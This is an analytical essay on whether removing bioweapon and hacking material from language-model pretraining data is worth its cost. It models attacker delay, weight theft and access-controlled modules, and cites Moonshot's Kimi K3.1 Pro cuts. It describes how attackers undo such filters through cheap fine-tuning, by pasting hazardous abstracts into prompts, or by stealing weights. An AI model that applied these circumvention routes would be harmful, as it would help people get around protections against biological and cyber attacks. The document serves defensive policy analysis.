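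Existing unfiltered models will also remain available, because nobody can recall the copies, but they will fall behind newer models. A filter on new models therefore mainly restricts access to abilities that the best unfiltered model lacks. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in 2025. If some developers stay that close and release their open-weight models unfiltered, a filter on the leading closed model would keep a given ability from the public for less than a year. If developers adopted a common filtering standard, the delay could be much longer, depending on how quickly those who had not joined caught up.

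### What a delay is worth

Attacker costs also fall over time without any effort by the attacker. Suppose undoing a filter takes $8,000 of computing today. That will fall below $100 in seven years if the price halves every year, or in two years if it falls tenfold every year.

Expertise may also be getting easier to obtain, which matters more because filtering depends more on expertise being scarce. Park and Park report that AI tools have made finding software flaws much more efficient and opened the work to a wider range of people. Human developers are struggling to check and repair these flaws, so the backlog is growing. The improvement in laboratory advice that Rodriguez and colleagues reported suggests that biology may follow a similar path. Other obstacles should shrink more slowly, including the price of laboratory equipment and materials and the risk that a supplier or colleague becomes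 suspicious.

Defenders of filtering can answer that even a temporary delay is useful. In Kerckhoffs's example of a besieged commander, an order to attack at dawn is worthless to the enemy by noon, so a short delay protects it completely. The commander's report, however, stays valuable for as long as the siege lasts. Dangerous biology is more like the report, because instructions for making a pathogen will still work next year. A delay reduces the danger only if someone uses the time to find the attacker or prepare for the attack.

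The longer an attack takes to prepare, the more likely the attackers are to be caught. Suppose a group planning an attack has a 5 percent chance each month of attracting police attention. If it needs one month, it will probably go unnoticed. If filtering forces it to spend a year looking for papers and recruiting a biologist, the chance of being noticed rises to 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent. The 5 percent and the year are invented, and the result depends on filtering causing months of delay rather than hours.

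Pavlovic argues for taking detection seriously because the advantage shifts to the defenders once an attacker is inside the fortress. Before then, the defenders have to guard every entrance, since the attacker needs to find only one. Once inside, the attacker has to hide every trace to avoid being noticed. Wilkins likewise recommends alarms that intruders set off without knowing, and compares them to the "nightingale floors" that warned of intruders in temples and palaces centuries ago.

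A developer can set up such alarms on its own service, for example to flag accounts that repeatedly paste in virology papers or test what a model knows about one narrow subject. It can't do this for a model run at home. The extra time then helps only if other people might notice the attacker, such as a company that sells DNA or a colleague who wonders what the equipment is for. Time also helps if governments use it to stockpile treatments or prepare vaccines, though they could do that whether or not anyone filtered a model.

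## When is filtering worth adding to the other safeguards?

A filter that delays attackers or raises their costs is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a developer expects N serious attempts to misuse a model during its useful life. Then

added value = N × m × d × H − C

where m is the chance that an attempt gets past every other layer, d is the chance that the filter then denies the attacker what they wanted, H is the average harm avoided each time it does, and C is the cost of the filter.

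A developer has to estimate d from attacks that get past the other layers, since a filter that stops many ordinary attacks may stop few of these. H is smaller than the full harm of a successful attack because it excludes harm the attacker could have done anyway, for example with an unfiltered model. The formula assumes that adding a filter doesn't change m, but m will change if the filter makes the developer careless about the other layers.

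### One filter, two models

Suppose two hypothetical models, one closed-weight and one open-weight, each face 1,000 attempts. Both have the same filter, which costs $500,000 and stops 30 percent of the attempts that reach it. Each stopped attempt avoids an average of $10,000 in harm, for example because one in a million would have led to a $10 billion disaster.

The closed model's other safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, so ten get through. The filter stops three of those and avoids $30,000 in harm, which is a net loss of $470,000 after the cost of filtering. The open model's other safeguards stop only 10 percent, so 900 attempts get through. The filter stops 270 of those and avoids $2.7 million in harm, for a net gain of $2.2 million.

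The filter works equally well on both models, but it prevents 90 times as much harm on the open one. On the closed model, even a perfect filter would prevent only $100,000 of harm. For the filter to justify its cost, each denial would have to prevent about $167,000 of harm on the closed model, compared with about $1,850 on the open model.

Using the same d for both models overstates the filter's benefit on the open one, because attackers can alter that model. If the filter denies only 5 percent of the attempts that reach it on the open model, it stops 45 and avoids $450,000 of harm, slightly less than it costs. The case for filtering open models therefore depends on the filter stopping at least a small share of attempts by people who can alter the model. In this example, it has to stop about one in eighteen attempts to cover its cost.

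### A small chance of theft

The closed model's other layers protect it only while the weights stay secret. Suppose those layers would stop 10 percent of attempts, as with the open model, if someone stole the weights and posted them online. The average number of attempts that get through then depends on the chance of theft.

| Chance of theft | Attempts past the other layers | Stopped by the filter | Harm avoided |
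|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 3 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 18.9 | 5.7 | $57,000 |
| 5% | 54.5 | 16.4 | $164,000 |
| 10% | 99 | 29.7 | $297,000 |
| 20% | 188 | 56.4 | $564,000 |

A 1 percent chance of successful theft nearly doubles the filter's benefit, but the chance has to reach about 18 percent before the filter is worth adding.

These figures again assume that the filter works as well against people with the weights as against everyone else. If it stops only 5 percent of their attempts and the chance of theft is 5 percent, the filter is worth $51,000 instead of $164,000. A thief might also keep the weights private. An intelligence service that did so would make fewer attempts, but it could easily afford the computing and the biologists needed to undo the filter.

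### What a filter costs

The computing required is probably filtering's smallest drawback. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $11,500 at $4 an hour, and about 18 percent of the chip time they needed to pretrain one model. Their own estimate of under 1 percent counts arithmetic operations instead of chip time. The two figures may differ because the word search ran on ordinary processors, leaving the H100s idle for much of the time.

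The cost of filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model. Filtering the same text for a model ten times as large would cost the same and make up a tenth as large a share of the training cost. A developer can also train several models on one filtered corpus.

If computing were the only cost, the filter would be worth adding even to a closed model with no chance of theft, because its $30,000 benefit would exceed the $11,500 computing cost. The $500,000 cost in the example is therefore mostly lost usefulness, roughly the total if 10,000 biologists each lost $50 worth of help. The decision for a closed model depends largely on whether a filter can be effective without removing much legitimate science.

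The evidence on whether filtering harms a model's general abilities is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss, but they warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford's filter slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to the medical content it removed, but not in other sciences. Wei's account of Anthropic's experience with broad filters was much less favorable.

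Hazardous subjects also have legitimate uses, which even a perfectly accurate filter removes. Maiwald and colleagues could remove viral proteins with almost no effect on predictions about other proteins, but vaccine designers want predictions about viruses. A chatbot trained without virology is also less useful to a doctor during an epidemic.

A developer who wants to limit such losses might start with a narrow filter. Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broader filter removed 42 times as many entries, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. The first documents a filter removes may therefore matter much more than the last ones, although the broader filter's advantage grew with model size.

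The remaining drawback is that filtering decisions are hard to revise after training. If biologists identify a new hazard by then, the developer has to pretrain again or leave it unfiltered until the next model.

Removing too much text is easier to correct than removing too little. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. They infer that a developer could later teach a filtered model the missing material at a reasonable cost, without restarting training. This favors removing text when in doubt. But an attacker with the same material could also teach it to the model. Rathi and Radford expect this to remain quite expensive for an attacker, though the fine-tuning experiments on smaller models cost less than $100.

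### Giving approved users the missing material

A developer could avoid much of the loss to science by giving people with a good reason access to the withheld knowledge. The simplest way, which Kyle O'Brien suggests, is to offer approved users a second model trained without the filtering.

Training a separate model for every group would be expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper design in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, giving each sensitive subject a small module that the developer can switch off, much like the compartments Anthropic described. One training run with four modules (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language) replaced five separately filtered runs at a fifth of the cost.

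In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, models with the modules switched off closely resembled filtered models. They also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did, although the attack used only about half a million tokens. When the researchers left some of the sensitive documents unlabeled, the modules worked far better than a filter, which lets unlabeled documents through.

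Both designs lose much of filtering's protection against theft, because a thief who copies the complete model, or the modules along with the rest of the model, also gets the virology knowledge. That protection was the strongest reason to filter a closed model, so a developer that adopts either design has to store the sensitive part separately and under tighter security.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a database for trusted users, which would keep the hazardous material entirely out of the model's weights. If a new document appeared, or an old one was newly recognized as hazardous, the database would need updating but the model would not need retraining.

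*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed plan for guarding such a collection, although it was written for biological data rather than documents for a chatbot. The plan sorts data into five levels, from the vast majority of biological data, which carries no restrictions, to data on altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones. Researchers would work with the most sensitive data by sending their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure system that releases only checked results.

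The plan also includes limits on how much a user can download, hidden marks that identify the source of a leaked copy, and decoy records that no honest project would need. Restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives. Some of these measures would also apply to a chatbot's database. But a chatbot's answers are harder to check than downloads, because a clear enough explanation of a hazardous document is as dangerous as the document.

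If the database leaked, whoever obtained it could paste its documents into any filtered model, including other companies' models, or use them for fine-tuning. The developer would also have selected the documents for the attacker. In the example with a 5 percent chance of theft, if half of all thieves also take the database, the filter's benefit falls from $164,000 to $96,000.

The database is therefore a good idea only if the developer keeps it well away from the weights, preferably under another organization's control. It also can't secure what is already public, because locking up the developer's copy of a published paper leaves other copies available in places like university libraries. Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on newly created data for this reason.

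### What developers say they filter

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues compared such statements and found that no developer had given precise details in them of what it removed, how, how much, or how it tested the result. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model at least names the four kinds of weapons material its filter targets. Anthropic published a method and test scores in the study by Chen and colleagues, but for experimental models, not its products.

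A general statement about filtering can also refer to a filter that targets something other than hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining filtering among its safety measures, but the filter it describes removes sexual content and personal data. The developers plan to add detection for specific harms in future training.

Moonshot published a more useful result in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced the model's growing ability to exploit software flaws to two sources. One was security material in the data for mid-training, the stage between most of pretraining and the final training. The other was security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming in the training.

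It then tested versions of the model with and without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks and the released version, which had them, on 81 percent, so in terms of the formula the cuts prevented about one in ten of an attacker's successes.

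According to the announcement on Kimi's website, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The cuts therefore tested filtering only during further training and could not remove what K3 had learned in its original pretraining. Constantin reports that K3 itself solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. Further training without cuts would have raised that by 57 percentage points, and the cuts reduced the increase by about a sixth.

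The benefit looks even smaller if an attacker can switch to another model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent, only about 5 points less than an unfiltered K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot defends the release on the ground that K3.1 Pro is no better at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a weak defense, because closed models come with classifiers and access controls that a downloaded model lacks. NIST's account of tests by American and British government institutes found that the safeguards on the earlier K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. (K3 was less capable than the best American models, reaching on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company, compared with 28.5.)

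Even so, a small reduction in successful attacks can matter on such a model. If the other layers stop almost nothing, a filter that stops one in twenty of the attacks that get past them prevents about 5 percent of all attacks that would have worked. By comparison, if the other layers stop 99 percent of attempts, even a perfect filter can prevent at most 1 percent.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can now download the model. Outsiders can test how well it hacks, but they can't measure what filtering achieved without a version trained on the unfiltered data. Every developer that says it filters could publish a comparison like Moonshot's, and the public would learn far more from it than from a sentence in a safety document.

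Hacking may be a bad subject for filtering because it consists largely of programming skills that developers want to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad knowledge domains than for narrower behaviors. It calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs, labeling errors and damage to data quality.

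### How much harm is there to avoid?

H is the least certain term in the formula. Suppose access to a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by r. A filter that removed all of the model's help would prevent a fraction 1 − 1/r of the successes that would otherwise occur.

The most direct evidence on r is Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices. At its central estimate of 1.4, a completely effective filter would prevent 29 percent of successes. At 2.62, the top of the plausible range, it would prevent 62 percent. At 0.74, the bottom of the range, using the models would make attackers less likely to succeed, so filtering would increase the number of successes.

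A range that includes all of these is too wide to show whether a developer should filter. The trial is evidence against the most alarming claims about those models, since a tenfold benefit would probably have shown up. But it used harmless tasks and covered only part of what an attack requires. Since then, models have outperformed experienced biologists on the computer-based tasks in *ABC-Bench*, so r has probably risen for that part of the work. It is much less clear how far r has risen for laboratory work.

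Even in 2025, developers' own assessments pointed to more risk than the trial did. O'Brien and colleagues quote several of them. Google expected that, within months, a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might give novices harmful help. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out significant help to people with basic scientific training. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

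None of these is an estimate of harm. "Could not rule out" could mean a 20 percent chance or a 0.1 percent chance, and the formula gives very different answers for the two. The companies were also deciding whether to strengthen safeguards in general, which is an easier question than whether to add a filter to safeguards they had already strengthened.

When the possible harm is a pandemic, though, the uncertainty is a reason for some protection. If there is a 10 percent chance that a denial avoids $1 million of harm on average, and otherwise it avoids none, H is $100,000, ten times the figure in the examples. The filter on the closed model would then avoid $300,000 of harm if the model had no chance of being stolen and about $570,000 if it had a 1 percent chance, which is enough to pay for the filter.

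### Cheap insurance or better locks?

One reasonable conclusion is that developers should filter widely, because filtering takes little compute, nobody knows how large H is, and a developer can't add a filter to a trained model after discovering that it needed one. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Yarin Gal, a senior author on *Deep Ignorance*, calls protecting open-weight models a massive remaining challenge and the study a significant step. Developers have few other safeguards to spend money on for these models.

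The same statement also takes the insurance argument too far. It quotes Gal's co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." But the filtered models nearly matched unfiltered ones when the right abstract was in the prompt. Filtering is useful as insurance only if it still protects when other safeguards fail, and a company that believed the statement might release a model it should have kept closed.

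One could instead conclude that the effort should go into access controls and physical biosecurity. For the closed model, the theft example supports this. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, the average number of attempts that get past the other layers falls from 54.5 to 18.9. That prevents about 36 successes, while the filter prevents about 16. Better security also protects against a thief who knows how to undo the filter.

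Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about protein models, for which less than $80 of computing was enough to undo filtering. They suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. They consider data controls promising because removing one family of viruses mainly affected predictions about that family, so a model apparently can't make up for the missing data by training on other viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues add that releasing models openly would be less worrying if attackers could not get the data for fine-tuning. Data controls would thus complement filtering by making it harder to undo.

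Physical measures work whatever model the attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can flag suspicious orders for human review. Suppose better screening would stop one attacker in twenty. Among attackers using the invented open model, it would prevent 45 successes, the same number as the filter prevents at 5 percent and far fewer than the 270 the filter prevents at its best. But screening would also stop one in twenty of the attackers who use other models or no model. If six equally popular open models were available and only one had the filter, screening would prevent as many successes across all six as the filter would at its best.

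An AI company can filter its own data next month, but screening DNA orders requires the cooperation of an industry it does not control, so its decision differs somewhat from a government's. For an open-weight model with dangerous abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, a narrow filter is worth its modest price even if it stops only a small share of attackers. If a company has a closed model and strong classifiers but its weights are still easy to steal, it would do better to spend its next $500,000 on protecting the weights than on filtering. It should consider a broad filter mainly if it can give the scientists who need it access to the removed biology knowledge, stored where a thief who stole the weights would still have to break in separately.
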